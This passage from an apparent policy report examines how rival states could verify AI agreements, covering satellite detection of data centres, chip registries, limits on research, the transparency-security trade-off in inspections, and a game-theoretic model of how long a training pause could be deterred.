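Harack and colleagues tested the prospects for verification under four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover this secret work too.

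They still conclude that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology. States could already verify some of these, such as a joint project to which each state contributes resources. They could not yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres, but serious work could make that possible within a few years. One method would combine special-purpose monitoring devices with a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard together and use to check confidential data.

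Rules on AI-enabled weapons are much harder to verify. Harack and colleagues rate their verifiability as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort, because the weapons move around and armies want to keep secret how they work. The pledge that Bessent reported after the Shenzhen meeting, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, is probably similarly hard to verify.

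Their third finding is that work done now would create more options later. A government can't order a tested network tap in a crisis if nobody has built one. Their optimism also depends on political will and on states accepting access that could expose commercial and military secrets.

If developers can spread a large training run across many small sites, as the first pessimistic assumption holds, inspectors have to know about those sites too. Harack and colleagues expect satellites and spies to limit how much a state could leave undeclared, but they don't suggest that either could see what every computer was doing. Their conclusion is therefore stronger for known data centres than for the world's chips as a whole.

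### Finding undeclared sites

Almost all the electricity a large data centre uses becomes heat, which the operator has to remove. A data centre drawing about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, might fit its computers into a building of 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment would look out of place at a building that small. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

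A state can use satellites to look for such signs without the other state's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above 10 megawatts are mostly detectable this way and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. A 1-megawatt site uses cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1-megawatt site has no distinctive outward sign.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every site below, but the sample included only four smaller sites, with capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but it doesn't prove that smaller sites are invisible. Intelligence agencies may well do better, since they have sources that outside researchers lack.

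The next table compares site size with the two thresholds in A and B's agreement, using the 40% efficiency assumed earlier.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Chance of detection if nobody is hiding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 290 days | High |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 290 days | 79 years | Much lower |
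| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 790 years | Very low |

A would therefore find the pause much easier to police than the duty to declare. B would need about 79,000 H100s to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year. If those chips were all at one site, they would be well within the range that satellites can usually detect. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only about 800 H100s in the same time. Deliberate concealment lowers the chance of detection at every size, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

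Electricity records offer another way to search, but only if utility companies cooperate. A data centre runs day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less power when people go home. But inspectors can't identify an AI site from a steady load of 10 megawatts alone. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres of at least that size, and smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency miners also use power around the clock. If the threshold is lowered to 0.1 megawatts, the number of data centres rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power.

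#### Counting the chips

Inspectors could instead start with the number of chips factories have produced and trace where those chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten use counts by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. But the data centres it had identified housed only about 3 million, or 15% of the total.

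The gap is large partly because Epoch focused on the biggest sites and used public sources such as building permits and company documents. An inspectorate with legal powers could ask the known owners where their chips were. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch couldn't trace to a company, it attributed 1.1 million to China, and the other 3.4 million belonged to smaller firms and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips too, which would leave about a million untraced. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million chips as fast as H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. Nobody has shown that such a cluster exists, and the missing chips could easily be in thousands of places, but public records alone can't rule it out.

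The counts also go out of date quickly. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch estimates that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, in figures published in November 2026 and announced in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A negotiator can use these figures to see which governments matter most, but an inspector would still need to know which buildings to visit.

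Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips, with the search for secret data centres as a supplement, because chips come from a few factories, whereas a data centre can be almost anywhere. The two also support each other. If a registry shows that 20,000 chips never reached their destination, investigators have a reason to look for them and some idea of who bought them.

### Why the threshold keeps falling

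As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to build systems that are just as dangerous. An agreement therefore has to keep lowering its compute threshold to cover those systems, and inspectors must then look for smaller sites.

Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10²⁷ FLOP of compute today and that requirement halves every year. A developer who wanted to reach it in 100 days would need about 290,000 H100s today but only about 9,000 in five years, which is slightly below the size at which satellites reliably find a site. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, the number would drop to 9,000 in just over three years.

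Better hardware adds to the problem. If a new chip does twice as much work for the same electricity, a 10-megawatt site contains the equivalent of 20,000 H100s instead of 10,000. Satellites can still see that site, but a 5-megawatt site can now do the work that used to take 10 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for an agreement that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A violator could reach the lowest limit by running only 290 H100s for 100 days. The proposal with that limit would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. Satellites can find only much larger groups, so the proposal would rely heavily on chip registries and human informants.

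Falling thresholds hinder the other two tasks less: monitoring known chips and finding secret chip factories. Inspectors can monitor a known chip whether the limit is high or low, though a lower limit makes monitoring more expensive because it covers more chips and owners. Secret factories might become feasible if older, simpler chips were enough for a violation, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect these factories to remain easier to find than the data centres that would use their chips.

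This is a strong reason to start a registry early. Once every new chip is registered, inspectors have to search only for chips made before the registry began. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold each year, those older chips would account for 30% of total capacity after one year and 9% after two. They would still pose a risk, because better algorithms would let their owners do more with them each year.

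### Could states verify limits on research?

An agreement could try to slow the fall by restricting the research behind it. In a June 2026 paper, Scher considers how states might verify such a ban, but leaves open exactly what it would forbid. He lists 28 mechanisms, five of which he says are not verification in the usual sense.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants |
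| Known laboratories | 12 | AI review of program code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what users ask models to do |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Protecting existing algorithms and data, keeping models that can do AI research from spreading |

Research is harder to police than training because it needs so little equipment. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

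The inspectors' task is less hopeless because many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need more compute to find out which are useful. Also, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI research. Inspectors could interview a good share of them and watch for unexplained changes in where they work.

Scher is most hopeful about automated checks at known laboratories. An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether the company broke the rules, so human inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. But inspectors would have to make sure the company submitted all its code and nobody could fool the system. Another option is to place auditors in the laboratory full time, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

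Several mechanisms borrow from arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff and inspect any facility in a member state at short notice, and the state has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded a short-notice inspection, so there is little evidence of how a government would react.

Criminal law could also reduce how much research inspectors need to find. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most companies and scientists obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative, and it also depends on governments enforcing the ban at home. A secret state project would have its government's permission to ignore the ban.

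His most interesting idea for limiting small hidden projects is to check the methods used in large declared training runs. A small hidden team might discover a better algorithm, but it would need a large data centre to get the full benefit. If inspectors reviewed the code at every large site and rejected unfamiliar methods, the team could use its discovery only on its own chips. The check would fail if the state also had a large undeclared site.

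Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, and the automation of AI research would make it worse. At present a secret project needs skilled people, who may talk or whose colleagues may notice their absence. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, the project will need little more than chips and a copy of a capable model. If a registry misses a few thousand chips, a state could then use them to train a forbidden model and to keep reducing the compute it needs for the next one.

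## Why would a state refuse inspections that reassure its rival?

Most of these methods work only if B lets inspectors or their equipment into its data centres. B might refuse even if it were complying with the agreement, because inspectors who count chips and read power meters can also learn where a site is vulnerable, which military projects use it and how B's best laboratory trains its models. A could use that knowledge to win an AI race or plan an attack.

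In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this problem the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure a state that its rival is complying, but not so much that the state would gain by attacking the rival. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

### How a deal becomes impossible

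In their model, B may arm in secret, and A may respond by arming, imposing sanctions or attacking. They can avoid those costs by making a deal. In a closed deal, A monitors B from outside with satellites and spies. If that isn't enough, they need an open deal, in which B admits inspectors, allows overflights or hands over information. An open deal must give A a high enough chance of detecting cheating that B prefers to comply. It must also leave B secure enough that A prefers keeping the deal to exploiting what it has learned.

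A simplified version uses the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and d = 0.9. Suppose A can detect cheating only through inspections, with the same chance of success in every period. B complies if that chance is at least 11%.

A also has to keep its side of the agreement. Mutual restraint is worth 3 a period to A, or 30 in total. If A breaks the agreement, it gets 5 once and then its payoff from the race that follows, normally 1 a period. Knowing B's weaknesses would raise A's payoff from the race, and if that payoff exceeds about 2.8 a period, A does better by breaking the agreement.

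| How much A's racing payoff rises for every 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Detection at which A would turn on B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 36% | Yes, between 11% and 36% |
| 2 | 11% | 9% | No |

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, A and B could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. B could allow full inspections without harming itself, and A would see any cheating at once and respond as it would have without a deal. Because such inspections could remove the fear of secret cheating, that fear alone can't explain arms races. This reasoning applies to an AI pause only if A could restart its own training without falling behind.

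### How strong is the evidence?

States rarely limit their weapons by agreement. Coe and Vaynman put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of global output. They examine three cases that together account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

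The trade-off appears in all three contests. Between the wars, for example, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown France how few military supplies it had. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. The 40% reflects the full size of these contests, and the trade-off accounts for only some of that spending. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block a deal mainly because the other side refuses the inspections that would satisfy them.

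Iraq shows how a government can misread a refusal. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed visits to his palaces and to the office in charge of his personal security. It feared that the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

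How much A should infer from a refusal depends on how often an honest state would refuse. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is cheating, and that a cheater would refuse inspections 90% of the time. If an honest state would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of cheating to 90%. If an honest state with secrets to protect would refuse 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 60%.

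### Where do AI data centres fit?

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley compares them using two measures from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes inspectors more likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

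Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: satellites can do much of the checking | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or restrict what inspectors see |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear materials: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: agreements almost always fail |

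They call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone". Of the five technologies they place there, an arms-control agreement covers only biotechnology. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no standing inspection system.

They expect military AI to end up in the dead zone too, because the difference between a military system and a civilian one may lie deep in the code. Daley places large training clusters between missiles and biotechnology. A big data centre is easy to spot, but from outside it looks much the same whether its chips are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one.

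A compute cap makes this easier because it covers both civilian and military training. A only has to establish that a run was too large, whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles instead of trying to tell army trucks from commercial ones. Violations would have been easier to spot, but civilians would have lost their vehicles. A cap on all training similarly stops companies from building useful models.

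Integration is a harder problem to solve. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. While checking a single run, inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. A uranium enrichment plant, by contrast, is usually separate from the rest of a country's armed forces, so inspecting it reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Nuclear inspections are therefore an encouraging precedent for finding violations, but a weaker one for persuading governments to admit inspectors.

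Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder in countries where the press is free and civilian companies own the sites, because outsiders already know a lot. By that reasoning, the United States would have less to lose from an inspection than China. But American companies would have many valuable trade secrets to protect and might lobby hard against foreign inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states might do better to regulate behaviour than to limit what anyone can build. Others can usually observe a cyberattack's effects without entering the attacker's laboratory, though only after the damage is done. The US-Chinese incident channel also requires no access to data centres, which may help explain why the two governments could pursue it despite their rivalry and the accusations of AI theft described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore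 alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

### How better monitoring can make a deal harder

Inspectors could use better AI to find patterns that people miss, but Daley argues that the same analysis would also extract more secrets from the data. Regular reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and published research to estimate when the next model will be ready. B also has to consider what A might extract from the same records in five years, with better AI.

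He thinks these problems feed one another:

1. B fears what A could infer from its data, so it hands over less.
2. With less data, A is less sure that B is complying.
3. A's domestic opponents of the agreement point to that uncertainty and demand stronger proof.
4. A asks B for more access, which makes B more worried about spying.

A technically better monitor can therefore reduce the number of agreements that both A and B would accept. Daley's main example is a modest agreement to declare large training runs in advance, so he expects the problem to arise even without a cap.

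This can't be tested because no AI inspection regime exists, but the effect of better analysis probably depends on where the data come from. If A learns more from its own satellite images, it needs less information from B, and B can't prevent this by refusing access. Coe and Vaynman list better sensing from outside among the developments that should make arms control easier. Daley's loop is a greater threat to agreements that depend on records from inside the data centre, as detailed limits on AI training would.

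### Three inspections or seven?

Nobody can calculate from science alone how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites, but the visits could also have been a cover for spying. Daley observes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspections.

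A made-up example shows why better instruments could not have settled the argument. Suppose the seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year, inspectors chose among them at random, and visiting the site of a secret test always exposed it. Three visits a year would give a 6% chance of catching any one test, and seven would give 14%. Under the earlier formula, the chance of detection must be at least G / (G + F) to deter cheating, so three visits would be enough if the penalty was at least about 16 times the gain from a secret test, and seven if it was at least about six times. Better seismographs would shorten the list of suspicious tremors, but Washington still wouldn't know how much Soviet leaders feared exposure.

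Both sides of the domestic debate also used technical uncertainty to support their case. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that made this easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley notes that the method was real, but the science did not determine either side's standard of proof.

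He expects the same dispute over AI. Negotiators would have to decide how large a secret run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents could always describe another way to cheat and call the agreement unverifiable. Koopmanschap and Barten, who treat verification as a technical question, concede that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may hinder it before technical limits do.

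Daley suggests that scientists from both countries test the tools together before their governments settle on positions. An international group of experts did this for nuclear test monitoring, and negotiators later used its ideas in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But the group's work took two decades, and AI is changing too fast to wait that long. Other events can also change how much doubt governments will tolerate. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can push rivals towards an agreement. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expect deception tend to choose intensive monitoring.

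### Can a state prove compliance without revealing its secrets?

The technical answer to the trade-off is to build tools that reveal little more than whether a state is complying. American negotiators devised one in the 1980s for the treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, it was a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both sides had resisted inspections anywhere and at any time but accepted this narrower scheme, even though it could miss some violations.

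Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that confidential computing, a privacy feature built into some AI chips, could do something similar for AI. A would see only the result of a program that both sides had reviewed, whereas a human inspector may remember anything in the room. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a version in which each side kept its data private.

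Privacy matters for both sides because the inspecting state may have secrets too. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and if the inspected state saw the questions in advance, it could train the model to pass.

Such tools could change B's decision. In the earlier example, a method that cut the rise in A's racing payoff from 2 to 0.5 would make the deal possible. It would also make a refusal more informative, because an honest state would have less reason to turn down a test that protected its secrets.

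Current tools may not protect secrets well. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would be risky to rely on against a determined effort by the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests using a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider which verification methods the two countries might both accept. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, for turning broad aims for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing, and discussions with public authorities and industry.

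One difficulty is agreeing on who builds the verification tools. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a participant in a joint project could hide a backdoor in the infrastructure. A neutral data centre would be an obvious target. If A and B gave the job to an international body instead, each might suspect the body's staff of spying for the other. Iraq had reason to suspect UN inspectors of spying for its rivals.

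Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what the tools collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability". Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he says it is still conjecture that a whole AI inspection system could withstand a hostile government. Filterability also wouldn't limit what A's intelligence agencies could work out from other sources.

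A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, could establish that a declared run stayed under the cap. Even with a perfect tool, the governments would still have to decide how low the cap should be, how much doubt A should tolerate and who should judge ambiguous evidence. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong favours joint scientific work on checks that protect trade secrets but calls it naive to think verification can take all the politics out of technology.

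These proofs also cover only declared computers, and searching for an undeclared data centre could require the broad access that B refused.

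## How soon must cheating be detected for a response to matter?

A may discover an undeclared data centre in B too late to respond effectively. A's most dependable response is to restart its own training, which requires no police or inspectors on B's territory but helps only while A can still recover its position. The response window is the time from the start of a breakout until a response can no longer restore A's position. In the penalty formula, A's reach is close to 1 during this window and zero afterwards.

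*Agreements Have a Clock*, which Gan published in November 2026, works out how long the window for responding lasts and how much monitoring would deter cheating. In its main example, B is six months behind A, and they agree to pause model improvements for 36 months while continuing safety research. B may then advance in secret. If A finds out in time and restarts, the two return to an open race, but if A finds out too late, B keeps its gains.

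### How much detection deters B?

In the model, each state values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both advance. A catastrophe reduces both values to zero. Its probability is 10% if both states pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
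|---|---|---|
| Advancing alone (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Mutual restraint (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Mutual racing (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Restraint while the rival advances (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so B will cheat unless monitoring makes cheating a bad bet. Let w be the response window in months, and let m be the monitoring rate, the average number of findings a month that A would make if B were cheating. Findings arrive at random, so the chance that A has found nothing after w months is e^(−mw). If B cheats, it can expect

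e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

B complies if this is no more than C, which means that e^(−mw) must be at most (C − R) / (T − R). Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.

With these payoffs, the logarithm is about 0.383, so a 12-month window requires 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, A would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme. A would have only a 32% chance of discovering it within 12 months, but that is enough to deter B. This probability equals (T − C) / (T − R), the ratio that also set the lowest acceptable discount factor in the repeated game.

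The two states also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. Each gains C − R, or 1.5, from the agreement. In the model, monitoring costs 27 for each finding a month, so neither state will pay for more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.9 months, for monitoring to deter B. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter B would cost more than either state gains from the agreement.

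### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

A 32% chance of detection means that a breakout would succeed 68% of the time. B holds back because cheating would not benefit it on average, but A is badly exposed if B cheats anyway. B might cheat if its leaders like to gamble or value a lead more than A thinks. If T were 4 instead of 3.2, A would need a 50% chance of timely detection to deter B.

Preventing a breakout takes far more monitoring than deterring one. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below some level β, A needs

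m ≥ ln(1/β) / w.

Limiting a breakout's chance of success to 10% over a 12-month window would require 0.19 findings a month, six times as many as deterrence requires. Monitoring at that rate would lower each state's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even with the most monitoring both states would accept, a breakout would have a 51% chance of success.

A government that insists on near-certain detection could therefore reject an agreement that its rival would have kept. But its caution may be reasonable if it is unsure of the rival's payoffs, since misjudging them would leave it with the worst outcome, S.

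### Why the window shrinks during a pause

B can catch up with A through its own research and by absorbing what A already knows, for example from published papers or stolen models. The second route, which Gan calls diffusion, closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81% of B's progress at first. As the gap narrows, B has less to learn from A and must rely on its own slower research. B therefore needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

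If B's research speed were constant, the catch-up time would be

catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the initial ratio of diffusion to B's own research. When u is close to zero, catching up takes as long as the original lead. When u is about 3.9, it takes twice as long. A leader whose rival depends heavily on copying therefore has more time than its lead suggests.

But B's potential research speed grows during the pause, because both states keep acquiring chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months, slightly faster than the 3.3-fold annual growth Epoch AI has measured. Quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so B's potential research speed doubles each year. If B starts a secret programme two years into the pause, it starts from the same capability as it would have at the beginning but can do its own research four times as fast.

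| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed to deter B | Value of the agreement after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each state. The agreement is still worth slightly more than that in month 18, but less in month 24. The window reaches the critical 6.9 months in month 18.9, after which at least one state would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. By then neither state has cheated, and A's visible lead is the same as on the first day.

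A fixed deadline for detection that is safe at first can therefore become useless later. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to find any violation within a year. If B starts cheating in month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but B overtook A more than a month before they found out. Nuclear inspectors also base their deadlines on how quickly a cheater could build a weapon, but an AI agreement would have to shorten its deadlines as compute grew.

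The agreement's end date depends most on the growth of compute and the cost of monitoring. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If compute stopped growing, the window would stay the same length throughout the pause. This is a reason to limit chip purchases as well as training runs, so that a state can't use the pause to prepare a faster breakout.

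### How could an agreement last longer?

A also needs time to act on a finding. Its leaders have to study the evidence and decide what to do, and its laboratories have to gather staff and chips for a new training run. The next table shows the last month in which the agreement holds under different delays and monitoring costs.

| Cost of monitoring | A restarts at once | A needs one month | A needs two months |
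|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts |

At the baseline cost, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Governments could reduce the delay by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a restart and keeping a team ready to carry it out. Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect. The model applies only up to month 31.8, because after that the 36-month pause will end before a secret programme can catch up. Plan A, a scenario with a five-year pause, would need the agreement to hold for much longer.

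The parties could also agree to match each other's safety research. In the main example, B learns about safety only half as fast as A. If B matched A throughout a 36-month pause, the chance of a catastrophe in the model's simulation of AI development would fall by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the payoffs raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. That makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Inspectors would also have to check the safety work, but the agreement would still last longer than before if this raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

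A can also slow B down. Halving the rate of diffusion, perhaps by better protecting A's models and algorithms, would lengthen the initial window from 12 to 14.9 months. A would need to secure its laboratories before the pause began, because B can keep learning from A's existing work after A has stopped.

### When the rivals are nearly equal

A pause is harder to sustain between rivals with similar computing power. If B relies more on its own research, so that diffusion supplies only 41% of its early progress, the window starts at 7.6 months and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. If B has as much compute as A and learns nothing from it, B makes up the six-month lead in 4.4 months. Deterring B then takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and at the baseline cost the agreement never starts. At half that cost the agreement can start, because a window of 3.5 months is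 then enough.

If the two states are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so the model needs a threshold for how large a lead is decisive. Suppose a decisive lead equals the progress a state would make in the first 12 months of an all-out race. The window then starts at 12 months, and the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If six months of progress is decisive, the agreement never starts.

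How long the agreement lasts also depends on what each side expects from a race. If A would win 55% of the control instead of half, B has less to gain from the pause and more to gain from cheating, so the agreement ends in month 10.8. At 60%, it ends in month 2.9, and at 45%, it lasts until month 25.7. A leader might therefore do better by offering the follower a larger share of the benefits than by spending more on inspections.

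### Would A really restart?

B will fear detection only if it believes A would respond. In the main example, A would respond because racing is worth 1.0 to A, and waiting while B advances is worth 0.6. Restarting adds to the development cost and the risk of catastrophe, but it recovers half of strategic control.

But if a two-sided race carries more than a 53% chance of catastrophe, and the other numbers are unchanged, A prefers to wait. B could then cheat openly, and no amount of monitoring would deter it, because A would make the situation worse by joining the race.

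Gan tests this with the higher risks from the simulation, in which an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, A's threat to restart is not credible. Continued safety research makes a race less likely to end in catastrophe, and after 6.1 months A would be willing to restart. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Lower risk doesn't solve the problem either. When the risk of a race is 28%, A would restart from the first day, but the states gain less by avoiding a race, so they will pay less for monitoring. The agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

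In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a worse catastrophe pushed both states towards a pause. Here, a worse catastrophe makes the pause more valuable but may also remove the threat that protects it. This problem is greatest when a race would be far more dangerous than one state advancing alone. With the payoffs in the main example, B gains by advancing alone only if it thinks the risk of doing so is below 34%. If both governments thought any advance was more dangerous than that, neither would want to cheat, and A would not need a threat. The problem arises for A when B thinks its own secret programme is fairly safe and knows that A is very afraid of a race.

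A could try to bind itself, perhaps with a law that ends its pause automatically after a confirmed violation. But A's legislature could repeal the law, and would have good reason to do so if A had been right about the danger.

### Which assumptions matter most?

*Agreements Have a Clock* acknowledges that no evidence supports the values for survival and control, and the end date depends on them. If the value of full control is raised from 4 to 8, then C, T and R become 4.3, 6.4 and 2.2, the critical window rises from 6.9 to 8.9 months, and the agreement ends around month 11. The monitoring cost of 27 is also invented. It covers only the resources monitoring uses up and leaves out what B loses when inspectors see its secrets, a loss that Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

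The model also assumes that every finding is true and public. But A's analysts might misread a power meter, leading A to restart when B hasn't cheated. If monitoring had a 1% chance of producing a false alarm each month, and A always acted on it, a 36-month pause would have about a 30% chance of collapsing by mistake. A would probably want to check the evidence first, but that would use up some of the time it has to respond. A might also learn of B's programme from a spy whom it can't expose, and have to choose between acting without public proof and waiting for better evidence.

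Another simplification is that the window ends abruptly. If A finds B's programme after 11 months of a 12-month window, a restart restores A's full payoff from a race. If A finds it after 13 months, a restart achieves nothing. A real lead would shrink gradually, so restarting after a late discovery would usually restore only part of A's position. The penalty for B would then be smaller, and A would need more monitoring to deter B.

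Being overtaken may also matter less than is assumed in the model. Suppose B cheats from the start and A doesn't respond until the pause ends after 36 months. B passes A's frozen models, but then has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of A's speed. After restarting, A is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which it does in month 39.6. The breakout therefore benefits B only if B can use its temporary lead, for instance to attack A or steal its secrets. If only finishing first matters, A has much longer to respond.

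The game has one round of decisions, so it omits the later rounds that could make cooperation easier. Even with enough monitoring, each state still races if it expects the other to race. Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it follows from growing compute and appeared in every variation that began with a window.

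### How fast is AI progressing now?

AI systems now help to build their successors, so a secret programme might speed up without any new chips, which would also shorten the window for detection. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this effect at one leading company. METR, an independent group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

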